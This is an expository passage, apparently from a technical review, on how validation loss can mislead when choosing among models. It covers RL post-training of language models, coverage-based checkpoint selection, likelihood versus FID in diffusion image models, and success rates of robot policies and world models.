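The gains were smaller in theorem proving, where a computer checks every step, so a lucky final answer doesn't count. Chen, Raventós and colleagues applied the loss to each step of a proof, and their best setting proved 56.5% of 2,000 theorems, compared with 55.6% for ordinary training. That difference could easily be noise. Five models trained with different settings, one of them the ordinary loss, together proved 62.2%, while the ordinary model alone proved 57.0% with the same total number of attempts. But five ordinary models from separate training runs might also have beaten one, so it isn't clear how much of this gain came from the new loss.

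### Which models do well after RL

The same problem can affect RL, because a model learns nothing from a group of sampled answers that are all wrong. With eight answers per group, model A would get at least one correct answer to one of its hard problems in only 1 group in 1,250, compared with 70% of groups for model B.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested how well developers can predict the result of RL from measurements made before it starts. They spent more than a million GPU hours training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments they varied the number of examples and epochs but drew all the examples from one dataset. In another they trained for one epoch on different selections, such as the shortest or longest solutions. The table shows the rank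 correlation between the predicted and actual order of the models after RL:

| Prediction based on | Llama 3 8B, same source | Mistral NeMo 12B, same source | Llama 3 8B, different selections | Mistral NeMo 12B, different selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

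When the training data came from one source, validation loss predicted performance after RL much better than benchmark accuracy before RL did. As Kang and colleagues repeated the same examples, pass@1 before RL kept improving while validation loss rose, and the models with higher loss gained less from RL. For example, Mistral NeMo scored better before RL when trained for four epochs than for two, but its scores after RL stopped improving at two.

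Validation loss couldn't be used to rank the selections because each had its own validation set. A model trained on short solutions may have a lower loss only because short solutions are easier to predict. Training on short solutions also raised pass@1 quickly, but the resulting models often did worse after RL than models trained on a mixture of lengths. Kang and colleagues recommend pass@64 for such comparisons, although it requires generating at least 64 answers to every problem.

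*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found a larger reversal in a 3-billion-parameter coding model. Longer fine-tuning raised the model's pass@1 before RL but lowered the best pass@10 it reached during RL from 80.6% to 48.1%, averaged over three runs. The study links the drop to a collapse in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It also notes that two checkpoints with the same pass@64 can differ greatly in entropy, so pass@64 may miss some of the risk.

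*SignalReasoner* (2026) reports a smaller example. During fine-tuning, the validation loss of its model for wireless engineering problems fell from 1.01 to 0.684, then rose to about 0.71. Starting RL from the final checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than starting from an earlier one.

Pretraining loss can also predict success over many attempts. Shen and colleagues tested fine-tuned chess models on puzzles, and across 36 of them, pass@k closely followed the base model's loss, with a better fit for larger k. Those models differed in size and amount of pretraining, so the result doesn't show that loss can identify the best point to stop fine-tuning.

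### Counting the answers that a model misses

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a theory of why success over many attempts can depart from cross-entropy. Let π(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the training data, and π̂(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. They define the coverage profile as

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

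This is the share of responses in the data to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low. It is a miss rate despite its name, so lower is better. If each problem has one correct answer, the model misses a problem when it gives that answer a probability of 1/N or less. At N = 32, model A misses 20% of the problems and model B misses none.

Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when a developer samples about N answers and keeps the best, provided the training data contain good answers often enough.

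Cross-entropy is the unavoidable randomness of the data plus the KL divergence, which is the mean of the logarithms of the same ratios, ln(π/π̂). Coverage depends only on how often that logarithm reaches ln N, so one enormous ratio can dominate the KL divergence but still counts as a single miss. Suppose a correct response occurs once in 1,000 examples and never appears in a training set of 500. A model that gives it zero probability has an infinite KL divergence but misses only 0.1% of responses.

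A low KL divergence does guarantee reasonable coverage, because

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\ln N - 1}$$

However, the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. In the invented example, it allows model A to miss up to 78% of problems and model B up to 80%, when A actually misses 20% and B misses none. The guarantee gets weaker as answers get longer, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. An excess of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the formula then guarantees nothing unless N is above about 60,000.

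The main theorem gives a better guarantee for a model that fits its training data as well as any available model could:

$$\text{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\ln N} + C_{\text{coarse}}$$

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Both C terms shrink with more training examples and grow with the variety of models that training could produce. C_fine counts even small differences between models, while C_coarse counts only differences in log probability on the scale of ln N. Neither term depends directly on the length of the answers. In the proof, every missed training example worsens a model's fit by roughly ln N nats, so a model with many misses can't fit best. Ordinary training should therefore give good coverage even if the KL divergence is still high.

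The theorem assumes that some available model could match the data exactly. Chen, Huang and colleagues also built a task where the model couldn't learn to match the data. They trained a small Transformer to write a path from start to goal on a given map. Each map had four valid paths, but the training data always used the same one. A simple rule picked that path in 90% of the maps, and the opposite rule picked it in the other 10%. Working out which rule applied was too hard for the model. Its KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but its coverage was best partway through, when the model did equally well on common and rare maps. After that, the model improved on the common maps and lost coverage of the rare ones.

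A simplified version shows why. Suppose the model can't tell the maps apart and follows the common rule with probability q:

| q | Loss (nats) | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, which matches the true odds. But with eight attempts, the model does better if it divides them evenly between the rules. Validation loss would not have revealed this reversal, and overfitting can't explain it because every batch used new maps.

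Chen, Huang and colleagues propose choosing between checkpoints with a tournament. For each checkpoint, the developer counts the held-out answers to which a rival gives at least N times as much probability, then keeps the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. With N = 32, model B beats model A by that margin on 20% of problems and A never beats B by that margin, so B wins the tournament even though A has the lower average loss. In the path-finding task, checkpoints chosen by tournament also had a better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

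The theory has had little testing on ordinary language models. Chen, Huang and colleagues also say it isn't clear how much coverage RL requires. The tournament doesn't require knowing the true probabilities, but measuring the coverage profile itself is harder. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) proves that no finite sample is enough to measure it reliably in general, because a tiny change in a probability can move an answer across the threshold. Reliable measurement is possible under extra assumptions.

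### When validation loss ranks fine-tuned models well

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the best evidence in favour of validation loss for single answers. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on four companies' datasets with various learning rates and batch sizes, producing 224 models. GPT-5.5 graded each model's answers to 200 test prompts by criteria agreed with the customer. The researchers compared only models with the same base model, dataset and fine-tuning method, which either updated all the parameters or trained a small set of added ones (LoRA).

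Lower loss went with higher judged quality in all four combinations of base model and method. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 for Qwen3 with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for Qwen3 with LoRA. The learning rates varied widely, so some of these comparisons were probably between good runs and obviously bad ones. In the Qwen3 full fine-tuning runs, where the losses were closer together, the correlation was slightly positive on two of the datasets, meaning that higher loss went with higher quality.

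Loss was a poor guide to which model family would receive higher grades. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size on some datasets but received lower grades. The two families use different tokenizers, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested flatness, which seems to help explain why some base models respond better to fine-tuning. Once they knew the loss, flatness added no reliable information about judged quality, but it was more useful for predicting which general abilities a model would keep. Across eight models trained with two optimisers, the rank correlation between curvature and instruction-following scores was −0.71, compared with −0.36 for loss.

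### When to stop fine-tuning

Even within one recipe, stopping at the lowest validation loss can end training too early. O'Neill and colleagues trained models for up to eight epochs and found that validation loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch, then rose by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Judged quality still held steady or improved up to the eighth epoch.

OpenAI's researchers had seen the same thing years earlier with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but they kept training because human ratings still improved (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found a wider gap between the point of lowest loss and the point of best performance in models trained to carry out tasks by imitating a stronger model. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest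 at the end of the first epoch, but the checkpoint that completed the most tasks always came from the third epoch or later.

These results fit the harm Kang and colleagues found. Extra epochs can improve a model's most likely answer while making its alternatives worse, so the best stopping point depends on whether the developer will use a single answer per problem, sample many answers, or continue training with RL.

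Repeating training examples can also help a model more than the validation loss suggests. O'Neill and colleagues found that replacing repeated examples with new ones lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons. But *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on difficult mathematics and science questions after 128 epochs on 400 long worked solutions than after one epoch on 51,200. Accuracy stopped improving only when the model had fully memorised its training examples.

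Kopiczko and colleagues found that the repetition caused no additional forgetting, but O'Neill and colleagues found that their models often lost some ability to follow other instructions. One Qwen3 model trained on customer support followed 73% of test instructions correctly after two epochs and 34% after eight. Stopping that model's training near the lowest validation loss would have been sensible, even though the loss was measured only on customer support.

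## Image generators: better likelihood, worse pictures

Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise, can reach a lower loss by giving real images a higher probability and still generate less realistic pictures. This seems to be mainly because much of the likelihood depends on detail too fine to see. But one system from 2025 achieved both good likelihood and good pictures by using separate networks for fine detail and for everything else.

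### Learning to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images in many small steps until almost nothing of the images remains. A network learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. To generate a picture, developers start from pure noise and use the network's predictions to remove the noise a little at a time.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps. At step t, the noisy image is

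$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where x₀ is the original image, ε is random noise, and ᾱ falls from almost 1 to almost 0.

The natural loss for such a model is minus the log of the probability it gives to a real image. That is too hard to calculate directly, because the model could reach the same image through countless sequences of noisy ones. But Ho and colleagues could calculate an upper bound on it, which is a weighted sum of prediction errors:

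$$-\ln p(x_0) \le \sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 + C, \qquad w_t = \frac{\beta_t}{2(1-\beta_t)(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, and β is the variance of the noise added at each step, which rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. C doesn't depend on the network. (The first step needs a slightly different term, and the weights also depend on how much noise the model adds back while generating. These are for one of the two settings that Ho and colleagues tried.)

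The weights are very uneven:

| Step | Share of noise, 1 − ᾱ | Weight in the bound | Relative to step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.27 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.19% | 0.074 | 13 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.010 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 92% | 0.0055 | 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.010 | 1.9 |

Ho and colleagues also tried a "simple" loss that drops the weights and counts the error at every step equally. It emphasizes almost clean images far less than the bound does, so training can focus on the harder task of removing heavy noise. This is the same kind of loss weighting as with tokens and sources in language models, applied to noise levels.

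### Measuring picture quality

Researchers usually report an image model's likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower is better. They calculate the loss with base-2 logarithms and divide it by the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

The standard measure of picture quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). Researchers pass generated and real pictures through Inception, an image classifier, and record its internal activations. They then compare the mean m and covariance C of the activations for the two sets:

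$$\text{FID} = \lVert m-m_r\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_r - 2(CC_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript r marks the real pictures, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single activation, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on real pictures, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 on generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

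A lower FID is better, and a model can score badly because its pictures are unrealistic or because they are too alike. But FID depends on the features one classifier detects, which may differ from what people notice. A model that copied its training images could also score very well.

### A slightly better bound and a much worse FID

Ho and colleagues compared the two losses on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs:

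| Training loss | Bits per dimension on test images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full bound | at most 3.70 | 13.51 |
| Simple loss | at most 3.75 | 3.17 |

The likelihoods are comparable because both come from the full bound on the same images. The gap of 0.05 adds up to about 154 bits per image. Both models did almost as well on test images as on training images, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. When Ho and colleagues trained the network on the full bound to predict a different quantity, the FID was still 13.22.

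*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* attributes the mismatch to likelihood depending mostly on details nobody can see. In the model with the best pictures, 1.97 of the 3.75 bits per dimension described errors with a typical size of 0.95 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The earlier steps of generation settle the large shapes, and removing the last traces of noise affects only these invisible details. Training on the full bound therefore strongly rewards a network for perfecting the details, which may come at the expense of the shapes.

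### A model that outputs noise 99% of the time

Five years earlier, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, had shown how little a good likelihood guarantees about pictures. Take an excellent model p and a useless one q that outputs only noise. Build a third model that uses p 1% of the time and q 99% of the time. Its log probability for any image x satisfies

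$$\ln\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right] \ \ge\ \ln p(x) - \ln 100$$

The mixture's loss is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher than that of the excellent model. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Ho and colleagues' two models differed by 0.05 bits per dimension, more than 20 times as much. A model with that advantage could therefore be changed to produce noise 99% of the time and still have the better likelihood.

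A model can also produce convincing pictures while giving new images a very low probability, for example by storing its training images and adding imperceptible noise to them. If q reproduces training images instead of noise, the mixture generates realistic pictures at least 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood again drops by at most 4.6 nats.

The mostly-noise model's low loss is misleading only for someone who wants to generate pictures. Suppose p gives a real photograph e¹⁰⁰ times as much probability as q does. Under the mixture, the photograph then almost certainly came from p, despite the 99-to-1 prior odds in favour of q. The mixture would therefore be almost as good as p at classifying the photograph or filling in a missing part, as Theis and colleagues point out.

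The argument proves that high likelihood doesn't guarantee good pictures, but it doesn't explain why training on the full bound made the pictures worse. A model that mostly outputs noise would have an FID far above 13.5. The invisible details are a better explanation for the worse pictures.

### Training for likelihood

Song, Murray and colleagues tested the trade-off more widely in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021). Their "likelihood weighting" multiplies the loss at each noise level by the squared rate at which noise enters the image. They proved that the weighted loss is, apart from a small constant, an upper bound on the KL divergence between the data and the model.

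It makes training erratic, because a few almost-clean examples can dominate the loss. Song and colleagues therefore added importance sampling, which draws those noise levels more often and gives each draw less weight. The objective stays the same on average, but on CIFAR-10 the variance of the loss fell from 98 to 0.07. These are the results for one of their four models:

| Training | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet 32×32 bits per dimension | ImageNet 32×32 FID |
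|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.89 | 8.40 |
| Likelihood weights | 3.06 | 7.88 | 3.91 | 17.73 |
| The same, with importance sampling | 2.93 | 5.34 | 3.85 | 11.20 |

With importance sampling, likelihood weighting improved the likelihood and worsened FID for all four models on both datasets, which is very unlikely to be a fluke. But Song and colleagues emphasise that the increases in FID were small and that the pictures showed no obvious difference in quality. The results are good evidence that likelihood and FID can move in opposite directions, but they give little reason to think people would notice the difference in the pictures.

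Likelihood was a much better guide when the loss weighting stayed the same. Adding importance sampling to likelihood weighting improved likelihood in all eight cases and FID in seven. For the four models with the original weighting, the likelihood ranking nearly matched the FID ranking on CIFAR-10 but exactly reversed it on ImageNet, although the ImageNet FIDs ranged only from 8.34 to 8.87.

### Reweighted losses as likelihood bounds

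Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, proved that many reweighted losses are still likelihood bounds, but on images with noise added. This holds when the weight, relative to the original bound, never decreases as the noise increases.

A case with three noise levels shows why. Let A, B and C be the errors at low, medium and high noise, each already carrying its weight in the original bound. For a clean image the bound is A + B + C. For a slightly noisy image it is B + C, and for a very noisy one it is just C. Suppose a developer multiplies the three errors by 1, 2 and 4:

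$$A + 2B + 4C = (A+B+C) + (B+C) + 2C$$

The reweighted loss is a sum of likelihood bounds for images with different amounts of noise. With multipliers of 1, 4 and 2, the bound for the noisiest images would have to be multiplied by −2, so the developer would reward the model for predicting very noisy images badly.

The simple loss of Ho and colleagues doesn't meet the condition, because its weight relative to the bound rises until the middle steps and then falls by about half. Kingma and Gao tested whether weights that meet the condition give better pictures. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a popular version of the simple loss had an FID of 1.85. Four of the five replacements they tried did better, with a best FID of 1.68, and the fifth was slightly worse at 1.94.

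This result makes the conflict look less fundamental, but it doesn't help a developer choose the weights, because equal weights also meet the condition and they reproduce the original bound, which gives worse pictures. Kingma and Gao used FID to decide which weights to try on larger images.

*Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (Shi and Titsias, 2025) extends the theory to masked diffusion models, which hide pixels instead of adding noise and are trained with a cross-entropy loss to fill them in. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the paper's 204-million-parameter model had an FID of 6.84 with the standard bound and 2.96 with a simple weighting. A weighting that rises and then falls worsened the FID to 11.14, although the same formula works well for ordinary diffusion models.

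Shi and Titsias dispute the usual explanation about invisible details. They argue that errors build up over the steps of generation, and that a bound for part of the process, with a perfect decoder doing the rest, is closer to the data than the standard bound. But nobody can compute the perfect decoder, so the two bounds belong to slightly different models, as they acknowledge. The proof therefore doesn't show that a reweighted loss brings the real generator closer to the data.

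### Separate networks for shapes and fine detail

The clearest test of the invisible-detail explanation comes from Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*. They took two existing models, EDM, which makes good pictures, and VDM, which has good likelihood. EDM removed the heavy noise, then VDM took over for the rest, with no further training:

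| Model | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet 32×32 bits per dimension | ImageNet 32×32 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |
| EDM, then VDM | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 6.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the models switched at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 800, roughly the noise level of step 8 out of 1,000 in Ho and colleagues' process. Using VDM instead of EDM at lower noise levels improved the likelihood by 0.58 bits per dimension, more than ten times the gap between Ho and colleagues' models, with almost no change in FID. Using EDM instead of VDM at higher noise levels cut the FID from 9.37 to 2.01 and barely affected the likelihood. On CIFAR-10 at least, likelihood and FID depended on almost separate ranges of noise levels.

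The trade-off therefore comes from how developers train a single network, and they can avoid it. Esfandiari and colleagues tested only one pair of models on small images, and chose the switching point by trying several. But anyone choosing between EDM and VDM by likelihood would still pick VDM, which makes much worse pictures.

*Loss Functions in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes models of points on a plane, where there is no invisible detail. Dropping the weights made little difference to the samples in most cases, as expected if invisible detail were the cause. But it can't be the only cause, because lower loss still went with worse samples when the models predicted different quantities. On clustered points, a model that predicted the original data had a bound of 0.68, compared with 2.36 for one that predicted the noise, yet the covariance of its samples was about eight times as far from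 that of the real data.

### Choosing by FID

Developers still tend to choose loss weights by their effect on picture quality. *Variance-Aware Adaptive Weighting for Diffusion Model Training* (2026) proposes weights that even out the variance of the loss across noise levels, and shows that they improve FID. Researchers who want good likelihood often treat it as a separate goal. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), for example, leaves improving picture quality to later work.

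Measuring the loss separately at each noise level helps, but it doesn't replace FID. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) subtracts the lowest achievable loss at each level, which is above zero because even a perfect network can't predict random noise exactly. In a comparison of only four models, those with a larger remaining error at high noise made worse pictures. But around one intermediate level, models with a larger error had better FIDs, apparently because they fitted slightly lower noise levels better.

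Some of the mismatch may come from flaws in FID. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) found that combining several diffusion models lowered the loss but did not reliably improve FID. Adding small random errors to a network's output also changed FID erratically, so a small difference in FID between two models may be weak evidence that one makes better pictures.

For some uses, validation loss is a better guide than FID. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) trained diffusion models on pictures of marine plankton to identify species with a linear probe. After a certain point, validation loss rose because the models were memorising their training pictures, but FID kept improving because the validation pictures closely resembled the training ones. As the models memorised, their activations became less useful for telling species apart, so choosing the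 checkpoint with the best FID would have produced a worse classifier.

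## Robots and control: accurate predictions, failed tasks

Validation loss for a robot usually measures how well a model predicts single steps in recorded data. Finishing a task can take hundreds of steps, each starting from wherever the earlier ones left the robot. Models with lower loss have sometimes failed much more often, in one case because the robot never started moving. But when researchers trained large robot models on more and more data, loss fell and success rose.

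The problem affects both policies and world models. A policy chooses the robot's actions, and developers often train it by behaviour cloning, which means copying what a person did in recorded demonstrations. A world model predicts the result of an action, so that a planner can compare possible actions and pick the best. A policy's loss usually measures errors in its next actions, and a world model's loss measures errors in its predicted next state.

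### How small errors add up

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 90%.

These figures assume that mistakes are independent. In practice, a robot may correct a mistake, or one mistake may lead to more by putting the robot in an unfamiliar situation. Li and Jiang suspected the latter in their chess models' late-game failures. Two policies could have equal errors on a single step even if a small deviation shrinks by 1% per step under one and grows by 1% per step under the other. After 1,000 steps, the first deviation would be close to zero and the second would be about 21,000 times its original size.

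### Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested whether validation loss picks good checkpoints. They trained policies for simulated robot arms on 200 human demonstrations per task, holding out 10% for validation, and ran each checkpoint they tested 50 times. In the Square task, an arm puts a square nut on a rod. In the Transport task, two arms move a hammer from one container to another. The table shows success rates, averaged over three training runs:

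| Task and input | Policy | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, object positions | no memory | 20.0% | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| Square, object positions | with memory | 7.3% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Square, camera images | no memory | 20.6% | 44.7% | 62.0% |
| Square, camera images | with memory | 35.3% | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| Transport, object positions | no memory | 0.0% | 11.3% | 17.3% |
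| Transport, object positions | with memory | 4.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
| Transport, camera images | no memory | 16.0% | 38.7% | 55.3% |
| Transport, camera images | with memory | 0.0% | 58.7% | 72.0% |

The best-checkpoint figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of 30 or 40 noisy results. But keeping the last checkpoint also beat choosing by validation loss in all eight cases. The loss was usually lowest fairly early in training, while the best success rates came much later. A larger validation set didn't help. When Mandlekar and colleagues held out 30% of the demonstrations, the lowest-loss policy with memory succeeded at the Square task 2.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the best checkpoint.

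Overconfidence may explain part of this. The policies output several candidate actions, each with a learned spread that expresses uncertainty, but the researchers ignored the spreads when they ran the robot. A policy that became too sure of its actions would therefore have a higher loss but still move the arm the same way.

Validation loss and action error also diverged in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026). Cowling trained four kinds of policy to make a real, low-cost arm pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. Two of them, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, generate movements by removing noise, as image generators do. Their validation loss rose to between two and five times its value at the first saved checkpoint, while the error in their actions stayed roughly level or fell, by as much as 29%. The loss scores the network at each noise level separately, but the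 robot uses only the result of the whole process. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through.

### Nearly equal losses and very different walks

Two checkpoints can also have almost the same loss and behave very differently. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), Block, Foster and colleagues trained policies to copy an expert controller for a simulated two-legged walker. Validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward over 1,000-step runs swung sharply, even from one training update to the next.

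Block and colleagues blame the swings on the small random changes that each batch makes to the parameters. These changes barely affect a single action, but the walker's movements can amplify them until it falls. Poor data could not explain the swings. The simulator and the expert had no randomness, the policy used the same type of network as the expert, and the swings continued even with fresh demonstrations at every training step.

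A simplified example shows why averaging helps. If θ is a parameter and μ its ideal value, let the loss be (θ − μ)²/2. The reward is high while θ stays within a small distance of μ and collapses beyond it, like a walker losing its balance. Training keeps knocking θ back and forth across that limit. An exponential moving average of the parameters,

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

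with a small γ, stays much closer to the centre. In the experiments, averaging reduced the swings in every setup and never hurt performance. Lower learning rates and larger batches also helped, but they slowed training.

Averaging had less consistent results on Cowling's real arm. It made no clear difference in nine of 11 pairs of models. In the other two pairs, the arm started moving in 12 of 20 attempts with averaging and 2 of 20 without. Yet validation error differed by at most 1.5% within every pair. The models in each pair came from separate training runs, so averaging may not have caused the differences in movement.

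### The arm that never moved

Cowling's most accurate policy on held-out demonstrations, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of attempts, the arm never left its resting position.

The demonstrations began with a short pause before the person moved the arm. Staying still is correct during that pause, so a policy that never starts gets those steps right. Validation can't expose the failure, because in every recording the person eventually moved. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. Validation error looked slightly worse, though the two versions had different validation data. Dim lighting also contributed. The room was darker than in the recordings, and the arm started more often in brighter light. Demonstrations recorded in the original light could not have revealed this.

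Across five sets of models trained on 200 demonstrations, lower validation error went with lower success, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. This is a small sample, and the errors aren't fully comparable because Diffusion Policy had to predict 24 steps ahead and another policy, ACT, had to predict 100. The comparison between SmolVLA and π0.5, a larger pretrained policy, is fairer because both predicted 50 steps. Their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%. Counting only attempts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%, as the similar errors would suggest. The errors gave no indication that SmolVLA would often fail to start.

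### Does loss track success as data grows?

The strongest evidence for validation loss comes from experiments with different amounts of training data. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings of people, made from their own viewpoint. Validation loss fell almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the hours (R² of 0.998) and closely tracked how much of each task real robots completed after further training. *UniWAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robot and human data combined:

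$$L(D) \approx 0.03205 - 0.00302\ln D$$

where D is the number of hours. Each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 0.002, and success on real robots improved along with it. The formula reaches zero at about 41,000 hours, so the trend must flatten out eventually. Simulated driving shows the same agreement. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), driving performance improved consistently as cross-entropy loss fell.

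But more data improves both loss and success, so the two would move together even if loss revealed nothing else about a model. Cowling tested for this by calculating the correlation that the number of demonstrations alone would produce:

| Policy | Error and success, all models | Expected from number of demonstrations | Among models with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
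| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses cut | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Validation error predicted success about as well as the number of demonstrations did. None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant, but most models had only ten attempts each, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

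*EgoStudy* (2026) provides some evidence that validation loss can also be used to compare model designs. It tested two families of robot model, one of which also learns to predict how the world will change. That family had lower validation loss on robot data and higher success in simulation. Within each family, lower loss also coincided with higher success at all three amounts of human data tested.

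Developers may learn more from recorded data by measuring action errors only during the critical parts of a task. In *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), this measure correlated better with success than the ordinary error did, in simulation and on real robots. It can still penalise a policy that uses a valid method missing from the demonstrations. Developers who plan further training may also need to measure pass@N, as with the language models that Kang and colleagues studied. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that robot policies with similar pass@1 but different pass@N for large N performed differently after further training.

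### Accurate world models that plan badly

World models have a further problem, which Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named in the title of *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers train the model to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and action a, then a planner uses it to find the actions with the highest total reward r:

$$\text{training: } \max_\theta \sum_i \ln p_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i), \qquad \text{control: } \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

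The prediction loss doesn't include the reward, so it penalizes an error that ruins the plan no more than an equally large error in a state the robot will never visit.

Lambert and colleagues tested 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called the half cheetah. The table shows the correlation between a model's likelihood on validation data (higher likelihood means lower loss) and the reward it earned:

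| Validation data | Cart and pole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs collected while learning the task | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| States from across the whole range | −0.06 | 0.19 |

For the cart, likelihood was a useful guide only when the validation data came from states that a working controller would visit. Scoring consecutive steps from a run instead of shuffled ones also raised the correlation slightly.

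They then searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. By changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, they cut the cart's reward from 176 to 98 while slightly improving the likelihood. Ordinary training doesn't involve such a search, but the result shows that a model with a good validation loss can still control badly.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near an ideal run:

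$$w = c\,e^{-d}$$

Here d is the distance from the nearest point on that run. With c = 1, a point on the run counts fully and one at a distance of 3 counts for 5%. The weighting improved control when there was little training data, but results varied more with larger datasets. Using only data very close to the ideal run made control worse, because the model had not learned what happens when the cart strays from it. The method also requires knowing the ideal run in advance. Weighting by reward would avoid this requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expect it to neglect the states that lead to the goal.

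Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, proposed training the model and policy on one shared objective. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, found that the internal states of four world models recorded the position of the robot's hand less precisely than the task required. They made a simpler change, adding a loss on the quantities that define success, which raised success rates by about 3.5 percentage points on two tasks.

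### Predictions that look right

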